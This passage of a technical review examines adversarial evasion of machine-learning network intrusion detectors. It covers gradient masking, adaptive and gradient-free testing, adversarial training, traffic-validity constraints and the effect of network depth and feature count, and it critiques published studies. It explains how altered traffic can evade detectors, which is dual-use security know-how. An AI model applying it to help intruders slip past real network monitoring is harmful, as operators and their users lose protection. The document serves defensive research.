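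If a defence adds random noise inside a network with hidden layers, the gradient from one run can point in a poor direction, so the attack should average the gradient over many runs. The test should also score each altered flow many times. Suppose the three-feature detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each feature. The altered flow, with its logit of −0.3, then evades detection about 63% of the time, so a test that scores it only once could record either an evasion or an alarm. That evasion rate would satisfy an intruder who can tolerate being caught occasionally.

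A sound test also includes at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that computed gradients through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used a substitute for the defence's gradient. Against another, CRDR, the attack with true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if a defence doesn't obscure its gradient. However, the attack with the substitute sometimes did better at the largest budget.

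A gradient-free attack can fail because it ran out of queries, so its query count belongs in the results. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), which concerns malicious programs instead of traffic, reports this well. One gradient-free attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries and a limit of 5,000. Another succeeded 18.7% of the time, with an average of 1,923 and a limit of 3,000. These rates were similar to or below those of its gradient attacks, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine robustness. That interpretation is reasonable, but the rates might still rise with more queries.

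A defence tested against a white-box attacker should also be tested with black-box attacks, which don't need the detector's gradient, because a white-box attacker can use them too. elShehaby and Matrawy assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and argue that a defence that works under conditions this favourable to the attacker should be even more valuable in realistic ones. That would be right if their experiments included the best attack such an attacker could run, but they consider only FGSM, PGD and BIM, which all rely on the gradient. If a detector masks its gradient, all three can do worse than an outsider who only sends queries.

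Finally, the test should cover a range of budgets. An attacker with more freedom, knowledge or computing power can always do at least as well as one with less, so results that contradict this point to a problem with the attack. The usual warning signs of masking are:

- The success rate stays flat or falls as the budget rises.
- A single-step attack beats an iterative one at the same budget.
- Black-box or transferred examples succeed more often than white-box ones.
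- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- The computed gradient is exactly zero for many inputs.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* found the first sign on one network, where the success of an automated form of PGD did not rise steadily with ε. The hardened three-feature detector is an extreme case, because FGSM fails on the example flow even at ε = 10, a budget large enough to turn the flow into almost anything.

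### What changes when the input is traffic

The attack's search has to include the domain constraints, because checking them only afterwards can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose the packet rate in the earlier example flow is fixed because the flood depends on it. A tester who runs FGSM on all three features at ε = 0.75 and then discards every result with a changed packet rate will discard them all, because FGSM always changes it. The detector then appears unbeatable. But an attack that changes only packet size and duration, within the same budget, lowers the logit by 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, to just below zero, and evades the detector.

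Constraints also make masked gradients harder to detect. On images, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can turn any picture into any other. Altered flood traffic must still work as a flood, so the attack's success rate may level off below 100% even if gradients aren't masked. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can repeat the attack without the constraints. If the success rate still levels off below 100%, masked gradients are the more likely cause.

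An intruder also gets few queries and little feedback. A black-box attacker can send an image classifier thousands of queries and read the label each time, but an intrusion detector doesn't normally report its labels to the sender, and every malicious flow sent as a query might raise an alarm. elShehaby and Matrawy describe these detectors as internal systems that outsiders can't query at all. The gradient-free check is therefore worth running twice, with plenty of queries to look for masking and with a realistic limit to estimate the threat. A low success rate under the strict limit suggests that the threat to the operator is low, but it is weak evidence that the defence works, because an undefended detector might have done just as well.

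### An adaptive black-box study from 2025

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) tests an evasion attack by an intruder who never sees a label. The intruder makes small random changes to traffic, watches indirect signs of how the monitoring system responds, and uses statistical tests to infer which features matter most. The intruder then alters those features, with a stated perturbation of 0.15 standard deviations. The paper calls the attack "adaptive" because it adjusts to the target's reactions. The target had no defence against adversarial examples, so this was not an adaptive attack in the usual sense.

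The target was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. It was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains many recording errors. The attack reduced its recall from 97% to 44% and its accuracy from 99.25% to 48%.

The fall in recall is the more informative result, because the accuracy figures before and after the attack seem to come from different mixes of traffic. By the paper's definitions, precision and recall of 97% with 99.25% accuracy imply that about one test flow in eight was malicious. The figures after the attack imply about one in two. They also imply that nearly half of the benign flows raised alarms, so the experiment probably altered benign traffic as well, which an intruder usually can't do.

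The attack may also be unrealistic. It changes features such as duration and packet rate independently, although packet rate is packet count divided by duration, and the paper reports no check that the altered flows still carried out the intrusion.

Ennaji and colleagues then added an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, and trained it on both benign and altered traffic. It caught only 16% of the altered traffic, and 46% of its alarms were false. The attack was not tailored to this detector, so the isolation forest failed the easiest kind of test. The result is weak evidence about defences designed to resist adversarial examples.

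### Adaptive tests of published traffic defences

The 2024 survey by Ennaji and colleagues observed that research on intrusion detectors had only partially addressed adaptive attacks, and recommended testing against them. Some recent work still relies on fixed attacks. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked three kinds of classifier on ACI-IoT-2023, which contains over 1.2 million flows. They used FGSM and PGD with ε between 0.01 and 0.1 on standardised features, and did not enforce domain constraints. One of the neural networks kept 95.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01. All the attacks relied on the gradients of neural networks, so they did not check that figure with a gradient-free attack.

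No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested published traffic defences the way Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detection methods, although a less prominent one may exist. *NetDiffuser* (2026) comes closest. It generates adversarial traffic with a diffusion model, a network that produces data by removing noise step by step, and tests it against two published detection methods. One, MANDA, was made for intrusion detectors and flags a flow if its position relative to the data manifold conflicts with the detector's label, or if it lies very close to the decision boundary. The other, Artifact, is an image-recognition method that was adapted to traffic for the study. For the test to be adaptive, the new attack's objective would have to include both of MANDA's checks, just as the combined function included Gong's filter.

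## How does adversarial training work on network traffic?

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to every flow:

min_θ E [ max_(δ ∈ S) J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to a flow x with label y, S is the set of allowed changes (for example, all those that move no feature by more than ε), and E is the average over the training data. The maximisation inside the brackets is an evasion attack, and the minimisation outside it is training. This min-max objective became the standard formulation after Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017. Finding the exact maximum usually takes too much computation for a network with hidden layers, so the defender approximates it with a few steps of PGD.

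### One training step

For each batch of flows, the defender runs the attack against the detector's current weights, adds the altered flows to the batch with their true labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss. For the next batch, the defender reruns the attack against the updated weights.

On the three-feature detector, an attack with ε = 0.4 turns the example flow (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.2, 0), which the detector rates only 43% likely to be malicious. The true label is still malicious, so the error is 0.57. The logistic regression update multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to the bias. Each weight changes by the same amount times its feature's value. With a learning rate of 1 and the altered flow as the only training example, the weights go from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.11, −0.89, 0.5), and the bias goes from −0.5 to 0.07. The altered flow's logit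 rises from −0.3 to 0.32, so the detector now catches it. Repeating the attack with the same ε produces the same altered flow and fails. Evasion now takes an ε of about 0.49, up from 0.31.

Most of that improvement came from the bias, which raises the score of every flow, including benign ones. The update raised the logit of a benign flow at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) from −0.35 to 0.25, which causes a false alarm.

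In a real batch the defender attacks benign flows too, pushing them towards the malicious side, and training on those pulls the bias back down. Raising every score then stops being a solution. What counts is the gap that remains between the logits of malicious and benign flows after the attack has pushed them towards each other. For one flow of each kind, the gap is

Σᵢ |wᵢ| (dᵢ − 2ε)

where dᵢ is the difference between the two flows on feature i, counted as positive if the weight has the right sign for it. With ε = 0.4, a feature widens the gap only if the flows differ on it by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Training therefore moves weight from features with small differences to features with large ones, which tilts the decision boundary as well as shifting it. The features that lose weight may have been useful on unaltered traffic, and that is one source of the loss in clean accuracy.

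The formula also shows why the protection depends on the training budget. A feature on which the flows differ by 1 still helps at ε = 0.4, but its contribution is negative at ε = 0.6. Training at 0.4 does not penalise the detector for using that feature, so an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can exploit it.

Deep networks have no such formula, and the defender trains them only on the flows that the attack finds. If the attack is weak, the network can lower its training loss by making its gradient misleading, so that the attack finds only harmless changes. *GADoT* (2022), which proposes a defence for detectors of flooding attacks, describes this as the model learning to generate weak examples instead of learning to withstand strong ones. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that adversarial training helps against white-box attacks but protects poorly against black-box ones,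 which is a common sign of gradient masking.

Much of the published work on traffic uses procedures that take less computation than the one above. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, reserve the name "adversarial training" for methods that keep generating new examples as the weights change. In adversarial retraining, the defender attacks a finished model once and trains again on the enlarged dataset. In adversarial fine-tuning, the early passes through the data use ordinary examples and the later ones use adversarial examples. They estimate that full adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, so the shortcuts are understandable. However, the examples used in retraining exploit the old model, and the defender does not search for faults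 in the new one.

### Experiments that test with the training attack

In one of the early experiments, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (*Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on NSL-KDD to separate normal traffic from attacks. Its accuracy was 99.61% on clean data, 14.13% under the strongest FGSM attack, and 8.85% under BIM and PGD. They then mixed PGD examples into the training data, varying the ε used in training and the share of adversarial examples (from 30% to 90%), and attacked each network with PGD at increasing perturbation budgets.

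Adversarial training helped, and a larger training ε helped more, up to a point. A strong enough attack still lowered accuracy considerably. Increasing the share of adversarial examples made a clear difference only when the training ε was 0.7. Clean accuracy fell slightly. The starting accuracy of 99.61% is probably inflated, since the test rows came from the same file as the training rows, and Sheatsley and colleagues got only 77% on the same dataset.

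PGD generated the adversarial examples for both training and testing, with no constraint to ensure that the altered rows described valid traffic. Running PGD on the defended network is still a reasonable first test, because adversarial training adds no filter or other component for an attack to bypass.

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a network called ADV_NN on UNSW-NB15, using 42 features and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They used curriculum training, raising the training ε from 0.01 to 0.2 over 20 passes through the data. The loss is the sum of the error on clean flows, the error on their altered versions, and two penalties. One penalises differences between the loss gradients at the clean and altered flows, and the other penalises differences between the two flows' values in the last hidden layer.

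ADV_NN's clean accuracy was 86.04%, against 78.56% for an ordinary network of the same shape. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Network and attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, PGD | 49.12 | 47.31 | 46.80 | 46.50 |
| Ordinary network, FGSM | 57.12 | 51.14 | 50.00 | 49.78 |
| ADV_NN, PGD | 85.90 | 85.13 | 83.70 | 83.70 |
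| ADV_NN, FGSM | 85.90 | 85.15 | 83.77 | 80.49 |
| ADV_NN, examples from a substitute model | 85.99 | 85.83 | 85.38 | 85.12 |

The PGD attack takes ten steps of 0.01 from the original flow, so it can move a feature by at most 0.10, even when ε is larger. This would explain why ADV_NN's PGD results at 0.10 and 0.15 are identical, and why single-step FGSM does more damage than iterative PGD at ε = 0.15, which would normally be a warning sign of gradient masking. FGSM is then the only white-box attack in the table that used the full budget of 0.15, so its 80.49% is the most important figure. If training used the same step settings, raising its ε to 0.2 also had no effect beyond 0.10. The substitute-model attack may also be weaker than it looks, because the paper's list of settings gives it only half the stated ε.

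Nearly all of the improvement probably comes from the adversarial examples rather than the two penalties. Under PGD at ε = 0.15, an ordinary network reached only 46.50% accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 82.25% with both penalties switched off and 84.07% with the best settings. The paper treats the 82.25% as evidence of vulnerability, even though it is far above the ordinary network's accuracy.

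ADV_NN was 86.04% accurate on clean data, but its recall of 0.98 and precision of 0.83, together with that accuracy, imply that it raises an alarm on about a third of benign flows, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary network. A random forest and a Transformer (a network that learns how strongly each input should influence the others) were over 93% accurate on the same data, and their figures imply false alarms on 6% or 7% of benign flows. Those models did much worse under attack, but an operator would struggle with a detector that flags a third of normal traffic. Flagging so much traffic also makes it easier to achieve high recall under attack, as raising the bias did in the worked example.

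ADV_NN's main test used the same attack as its training, and FGSM is closely related to that attack. The study describes no rule for keeping altered flows valid. Heydari and Nyarko acknowledge that they did not test gradient-free attacks or attacks optimised against the defence.

*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) combines adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation. The adversarial examples are meant to protect against specific attacks, while the random noise covers many directions at once. The undefended detector's accuracy fell to 26.49% under FGSM and 49.61% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the attacks that broke defensive distillation. The hybrid defence raised these figures to 96.57% and 89.20%.

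The test used budgets of only 0.0001 to 0.0009. On the scale of the example flow, 0.0009 would change the packet rate by less than 0.05 packets per second. If the undefended detector lost most of its accuracy to changes that small, it was exceptionally fragile, and many kinds of training might have fixed it. The results give little evidence about how the defence would handle an intruder who can pad packets or delay them noticeably. The two headline figures also don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the adversarial examples.

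### Attacks and budgets that the training left out

An attack can be new to a detector because it uses a different algorithm or because it makes changes outside the set S used in training. The second case is more serious because, if training has made the detector robust to every change in S, the algorithm that finds the change shouldn't matter.

*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) measures how recall changes with the number of altered features, using floods from the CICDDoS2019 dataset. It generates altered traffic with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from the real thing. The retraining data had five randomly chosen features altered per flow, and the test data had either five or nine. Recall fell from 0.9994 with five altered features to 0.8002 with nine for the model labelled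 TF, and from 0.5848 to 0.1631 for the weakest model, labelled DNE. A random forest's recall fell only from 1.0 to 0.9689. The same generator supplied both the training and the test examples, so the extra features are the likeliest cause of the drop. An intruder has no reason to stop at five features, and the tests altered feature values rather than the traffic itself, so even these results may not match real traffic.

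Random noise is a poor replacement for the attack's own examples. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) trains several models on examples from a GAN that aims for the decision boundary. Without those examples, every model collapsed completely under the GAN's attack. With them, nearly all performed at least as well under attack as on clean data. The exception was a training set in which Gaussian noise replaced the GAN examples for one class of intrusion, infiltration. On that class, the model collapsed as completely as it would have with no defence. This casts doubt on the noise half of Roshan's hybrid. The results are also only weak evidence for the GAN half, because the same generator produced both the training examples and the attack used in the test.

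Results are usually less extreme across a mixture of attacks. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, retraining cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. The size of the effect depended on the attack and on the training examples. The retrained models had a third label, "adversarial", alongside "normal" and "attack". Grosse and colleagues gave an image classifier a similar extra class, which a direct attack defeated, so the success rate might rise well above 0.25 if an attack took the third label into account. A wider review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), had already concluded that adversarial training works badly against attacks unlike those in the training data.

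The obvious remedy is a more varied training set. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Haroon and Ali generate examples with four attack methods, including FGSM and PGD. They divide the attacks into seen and unseen ones, which is the right way to test whether protection carries over to new attacks. TIKI-TAKA, in *Deep Neural Mobile Networking*, includes ensemble adversarial training, which takes its examples from other models that are already trained. *GADoT* also generates examples separately from the model being trained, using a GAN, and tests the result on altered network traces.

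If the adversarial examples come from a source other than the network being trained, the network can't weaken the attack by distorting its own gradient. But the examples also no longer target the network's current weaknesses, which is the purpose of the inner maximisation. Adding more attack algorithms won't help much if they all stay within the same small perturbation budget.

### Must the training examples be valid traffic?

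Gradient attacks readily produce impossible flows, so a defender might reasonably ask whether it is worth training on traffic that no intruder could send.

Training on invalid examples should still protect the detector against valid attacks, because a detector that withstands every change within a budget also withstands the valid ones. This protection may not extend to a valid attack that needs a larger budget than the training allowed. The training also guards against changes the attacker can't make, which can make the detector worse. In the flood example, the attacker can't change the packet rate, so that feature's term in the gap is |w|d. Training on invalid examples subtracts 2ε from it anyway, which pushes the detector to rely less on the packet rate.

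Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the question directly on botnet traffic from the CTU captures. Their realistic attack was *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), a framework for attacking neural networks with constrained inputs. FENCE groups related features into families. Total bytes, number of connections and bytes per connection could form one family, because the first must equal the product of the other two. The attack finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family so that the relations still hold. It uses binary search to find a change size that keeps the whole flow within the perturbation budget. Although the modified flow satisfies the constraints, FENCE edits features rather than packets.

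Dyrmishi and colleagues trained one set of detectors on FENCE examples and another on PGD examples. They used full adversarial training with five attack steps and a budget of 12, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change across all features. Every FENCE example satisfied the constraints they checked, and no PGD example did. They then attacked all the detectors with 100 steps of FENCE. Both kinds of training raised robust accuracy to 100% on all three botnets (the paper's discussion gives 99.70% for PGD). The table shows robust accuracy before adversarial training and the effect of the training on clean performance. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random botnet flow above a random normal one, so random guessing gives 50%.

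| Botnet | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Clean AUC, ordinary training | Clean AUC, PGD training | Clean AUC, FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 97.54% | 97.30% | 96.61% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 63.52% | 63.52% | 59.64% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 79.96% | 78.75% | 71.91% |

The PGD-trained detectors were not trained on FENCE, so this is some of the better evidence that protection can carry over to new attacks. The convincing evidence comes from Neris, because the Rbot detector barely works even on clean traffic, and the undefended detectors for Rbot and Virut already resisted most of the attacks.

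A detector that learned to resist one attack more or less learned to resist the other, seemingly because both exploit the same weakness. Both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than any other feature, and their changes pointed in nearly the same direction (the average cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

Training on invalid examples worked much less well outside network traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated the experiment on malicious Windows programs, where the realistic attack, AIMED, edits the actual files and checks that they still run. Under AIMED, a random forest kept 76.25% accuracy without a defence, 76.83% after retraining on PGD examples, and 95.24% after retraining on AIMED examples. Quadrupling the number of PGD examples brought no improvement. On text, training on misspelt words gave some protection,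 but less than training on synonyms.

A third attack in the malware experiment produced examples that satisfied every feature constraint the researchers had written down, yet retraining on them slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 75.75%. So passing the validity checks was not enough to make an example useful. Examples from this attack and from PGD changed the features in a different direction from AIMED's, and by far less. This fits the first weakness in the subset argument, since AIMED's changes lay well outside the region that the training covered. The PGD result may also be due to the researchers building those examples on a neural network but using them to retrain a random forest.

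### Training on packets that could exist

PANTS, the system presented in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024), goes further than FENCE by generating packet sequences. It combines an ordinary attack with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or reports that none exist.

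PANTS first uses PGD, or a gradient-free method for models such as random forests, to produce an adversarial row of features. Many such rows are impossible. For example, the shortest gap between packets can end up longer than the longest one. Other rows describe possible traffic that the attacker cannot produce. The altered example flow from earlier has 1,100 packets (110 per second for 10 seconds), but the original has 1,560, and an intruder who can only add packets cannot lower that number.

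PANTS therefore ranks the features by how far the attack moved them and tries them one at a time, starting with the largest change. It uses the solver to look for a packet sequence that matches the feature's new value and obeys the rules. The rules might be that the attacker can only delay or enlarge packets it sends, that no packet exceeds 1,500 bytes, and that the total delay stays below 20% of the flow's duration. If the solver finds a sequence, the new value becomes a requirement in later rounds. If not, PANTS drops that feature and tries the next. Finally, it recomputes the features from the actual packets, which captures any that changed as a side effect, and checks whether the classifier gets the label wrong.

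PANTS found successful adversarial examples for a median of 35.31% of flows across three network classifiers. When the task was to recognise real-time applications such as games, an attacker controlling the end hosts succeeded 81.12% of the time against a standard neural network and 99.80% against a transformer.

The training procedure is closer to fine-tuning than to the min-max loop. Jin and Apostolaki train the classifier normally, attack it with PANTS, and continue training on the original data plus the generated sequences. They keep the sequences that failed to fool the classifier, because those tend to lie nearer the decision boundary than the originals. This improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and the improvement extended to attackers with different or greater abilities than those assumed in training. The improvement was 142% larger than the one from training on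 examples from Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning. Training on realistic synthetic traffic that wasn't adversarial helped very little, so the traffic's validity alone doesn't explain the result.

Jin and Apostolaki also report that training on unrealisable examples lowers accuracy without making a classifier much more robust, which appears to contradict the botnet results. The results probably differ because the test attacks were different. FENCE changes features within the same distance limit as the PGD training. An attacker who edits packets has no such limit, and one well-placed dummy packet can change a flow's features a lot. The real attack may therefore fall outside the region that PGD training covers, as it did with malware.

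Valid examples are the safer choice when the defender has time to generate them. PGD took 0.12 seconds per example in the botnet experiment and FENCE took 0.95, while PANTS generates about 1.7 examples per second. A sensible compromise would be to train with PGD first and test the model against a small number of realistic attacks. The experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that if a small batch of invalid examples brings no improvement, a larger one won't either.

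### Limiting the loss of clean accuracy

Training on valid adversarial examples can still reduce performance on clean traffic. On Virut, training with FENCE lowered AUC by 8 points, while training with PGD lowered it by about 1. One likely reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped each PGD attack as soon as the flow crossed the decision boundary, a technique called friendly adversarial training. These examples moved the boundary less than FENCE's larger changes did.

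Many defenders also make the training less severe by mixing clean flows with altered ones, so that the detector keeps learning from ordinary traffic. Curriculum training makes it less severe by starting with small perturbation budgets. ADV_NN used both methods and still raised false alarms on about a third of benign flows, but the ordinary network did so on a quarter, which suggests that adversarial training was only partly responsible. The fine-tuning in PANTS has the best reported result, but Jin and Apostolaki changed both the training procedure and the kind of example, so either could explain it.

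*A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports 12.5% fewer false positives on average and 35% higher detection accuracy on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The framework combines adversarial training with balanced datasets, feature engineering, several models and extensive tuning. Balancing or tuning could easily have reduced the false positives even if adversarial training increased them.

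Few of these experiments measure how many extra false alarms adversarial training causes at the cut-off actually in use, which is what an operator would most want to know. AUC doesn't measure this because it averages over all possible cut-offs. If adversarial training raised all of a detector's scores, as it did in the one-step example, the detector could flag far more benign traffic at the same cut-off with no change in AUC.

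## Are smaller networks with fewer inputs harder to evade?

A detector that reads fewer features gives an attacker fewer numbers to alter, and if it has fewer layers, its output may change less with each alteration. In their 2026 draft, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a small network can therefore resist gradient attacks without a separate defence, which they call a "no-defense defense". Theory supports part of this argument, and the experiments support somewhat less of it than the draft concludes.

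### Why the number of inputs matters

An attack on a linear detector can move the logit by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as the earlier FGSM example showed. Suppose every weight has an absolute value of 0.1 and ε is 0.1. The attack can then move the logit by up to 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3 with 30 features, and by up to 1.23 with 123 features. A malicious flow with a logit of 1 could therefore evade the larger detector but not the smaller one, which would require an ε of just over 0.33.

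This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size when the detector gets more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that weights normally get smaller. Before training, software sets the weights randomly, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs each unit receives. This keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. With d inputs, the typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the attack's effect grows with √d instead of d. If the weights are 0.1 with 30 features, they are about 0.05 with 123, and the attack moves the logit by 0.61, roughly double the effect for four times as many inputs.

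Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs for a wide class of networks at the start of training, and found that the number and arrangement of layers made almost no difference. To test whether this still held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. It held after ordinary training, but sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the effect.

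The calculation also assumes that a flow starts equally far from the cut-off in both detectors, but extra features usually supply extra evidence. The previous section's formula for the gap between a malicious and a benign flow after an attack, Σ|wᵢ|(dᵢ − 2ε), accounts for this. If every feature has the same weight and the flows differ equally on each, both the original gap and the attack's effect grow in proportion to the number of features, so the ε needed for evasion stays the same. Removing a feature makes evasion harder if the flows differ on it by less than 2ε, and easier if they differ by more.

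One of the image experiments shows that discarding informative inputs can worsen the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used PGD to train networks on about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and on shrunken copies. The networks trained on the originals had a much better trade-off, even though they had more inputs. For intrusion detection, this suggests removing uninformative features, but gives little reason to expect a small feature set to be robust simply because it is small.

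Finally, the calculation assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently by the full ε. Domain constraints prevent this in real traffic, so it matters which features are removed as well as how many.

### Recall falls faster in deeper networks

Theory gives no general reason to expect deeper networks to be easier to evade, so the case for shallow detectors depends on experiments. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five fully connected networks on 78 standardised features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The smallest had one hidden layer of 64 units, and the largest had five hidden layers of 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units. They attacked each network with FGSM, changing each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows each network's recall.

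| Hidden layers | No attack | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 |

The extra layers brought no benefit without an attack. At ε = 0.10, the network with five hidden layers missed every malicious flow, but its accuracy was still 80% because most of the test traffic was benign.

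The difference is large, but depth may not be the only cause. The largest network has about 153,000 parameters and the smallest about 5,000, so the networks differ in size as well as depth. The network with four hidden layers also did slightly better than the one with three at the two largest budgets, which suggests that chance or width also affects the results. Testing five networks of the same total size, each trained several times, would separate these explanations.

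Nearly all the errors under attack were missed intrusions. For every network that flagged any traffic, at least 99.4% of the alarms were correct. The deeper networks may therefore have had decision boundaries closer to the malicious flows, in which case a lower cut-off might have restored some of the recall without adding many false alarms. The study doesn't report results at other cut-offs.

elShehaby and Matrawy ran the same experiment on MNIST digits and found the opposite tendency. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 35.3% with one hidden layer and 45.1% with five. They suggest that an image has so many inputs (784 here) that even a shallow network is vulnerable, whereas a flow record has few enough for a shallow network to resist. That is plausible, but the MNIST networks were only 87% to 91% accurate on clean images, and similar networks routinely reach about 98%. Poor training may have contributed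 to the contrast.

The study altered features without enforcing domain constraints, on the grounds that any change to packets ends up as a change to features. That reasoning covers real attacks only if they change features by no more than the tested budget. In the earlier invented flood example, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 packets per second or 30 bytes per packet, and an intruder could easily pad packets by more than that.

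### Testing depth, features and activation functions together

The 2026 draft extends the experiment to a repaired version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Encoding categories such as protocol and destination region as separate columns gives 123 features. elShehaby and Matrawy ranked these with an F-test, which compares how far apart a feature's class averages are with how much the feature varies within each class. They then trained networks on the top 12, 30, 50, 75 and 100 features and on all 123.

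They used the same five hidden-layer layouts as before and three activation functions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and bends negative ones smoothly towards a lower limit. They also trained networks with and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, here with a probability of 0.5.

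The draft reports about 2,200 configurations. Five depths, six feature sets, three activation functions and two dropout settings make 180 networks, so the total presumably counts each network once for every combination of attack and budget. The three attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, all without domain constraints. Four budgets, for example, would give 2,160 configurations.

Average attack success rose with network depth for all three attacks. It also rose with the number of features, except at the low end of the range. ReLU networks were much harder to evade than tanh or ELU networks at every depth, while dropout made little difference. The draft's 95% confidence intervals describe variation across experimental settings. They don't show how much the results would change if the same network were retrained from different starting weights.

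The table gives results on clean traffic for some of the networks.

| Features | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 99.53% | 97.47% | 94.65% | 0.9604 | 7.5 s |
| 12 | 5 | 99.74% | 99.86% | 95.82% | 0.9780 | 31.2 s |
| 30 | 1 | 99.94% | 99.10% | 99.91% | 0.9950 | 8.1 s |
| 30 | 5 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 0.9998 | 31.2 s |
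| 123 | 1 | 99.96% | 99.34% | 99.98% | 0.9966 | 9.0 s |
| 123 | 5 | 99.98% | 99.61% | 99.98% | 0.9980 | 37.1 s |

The draft recommends one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. This has a small performance penalty, although the draft claims it has none. With 30 features and one hidden layer, 0.9% of alarms are false, compared with 0.02% with five hidden layers, so the shallow network raises dozens of times as many false alarms on the same traffic. It trains about four times as fast, but that saves only 23 seconds.

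Cutting the features to 12 was worse in two ways. The shallow 12-feature network missed over 5% of malicious flows even without an attack. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, attacks also succeeded more often on the 12-feature networks than on the 30-feature ones. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that a network with so few inputs relies heavily on each, so even a small change affects an important input.

According to the linear gap formula, a feature strengthens the detector at ε = 0.1 if malicious and benign flows differ on it by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Many of the features ranked 13th to 30th probably meet that condition, so dropping them discards useful evidence. At ε = 0.5, the threshold rises to one standard deviation, so fewer features would be worth keeping. The best number of features therefore depends on ε as well as the dataset, and 30 is unlikely to be best in general.

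The method of reducing the features matters too. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, compared how much four methods reduced the damage from an attack on five kinds of classifier, using a malware dataset with more than 260 features and 16 classes. Two methods helped fairly consistently, one that ranks features by how much a model's performance falls when their values are shuffled, and one that ranks them by how much information each gives about the label. Principal component analysis, which combines the original features into fewer new ones, made a nearest-neighbour classifier considerably more vulnerable to altered test data.

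For neural networks, all four methods reduced the loss of accuracy, but the attack on the test data was weak because it added the same number to every feature. On a linear detector, such an attack moves the logit by that number times the sum of the weights, in which positive and negative weights largely cancel. FGSM's changes don't cancel because they all move the logit in the same direction. The study is better evidence that feature reduction can go wrong than that it protects against gradient attacks.

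### The comparison with adversarial training

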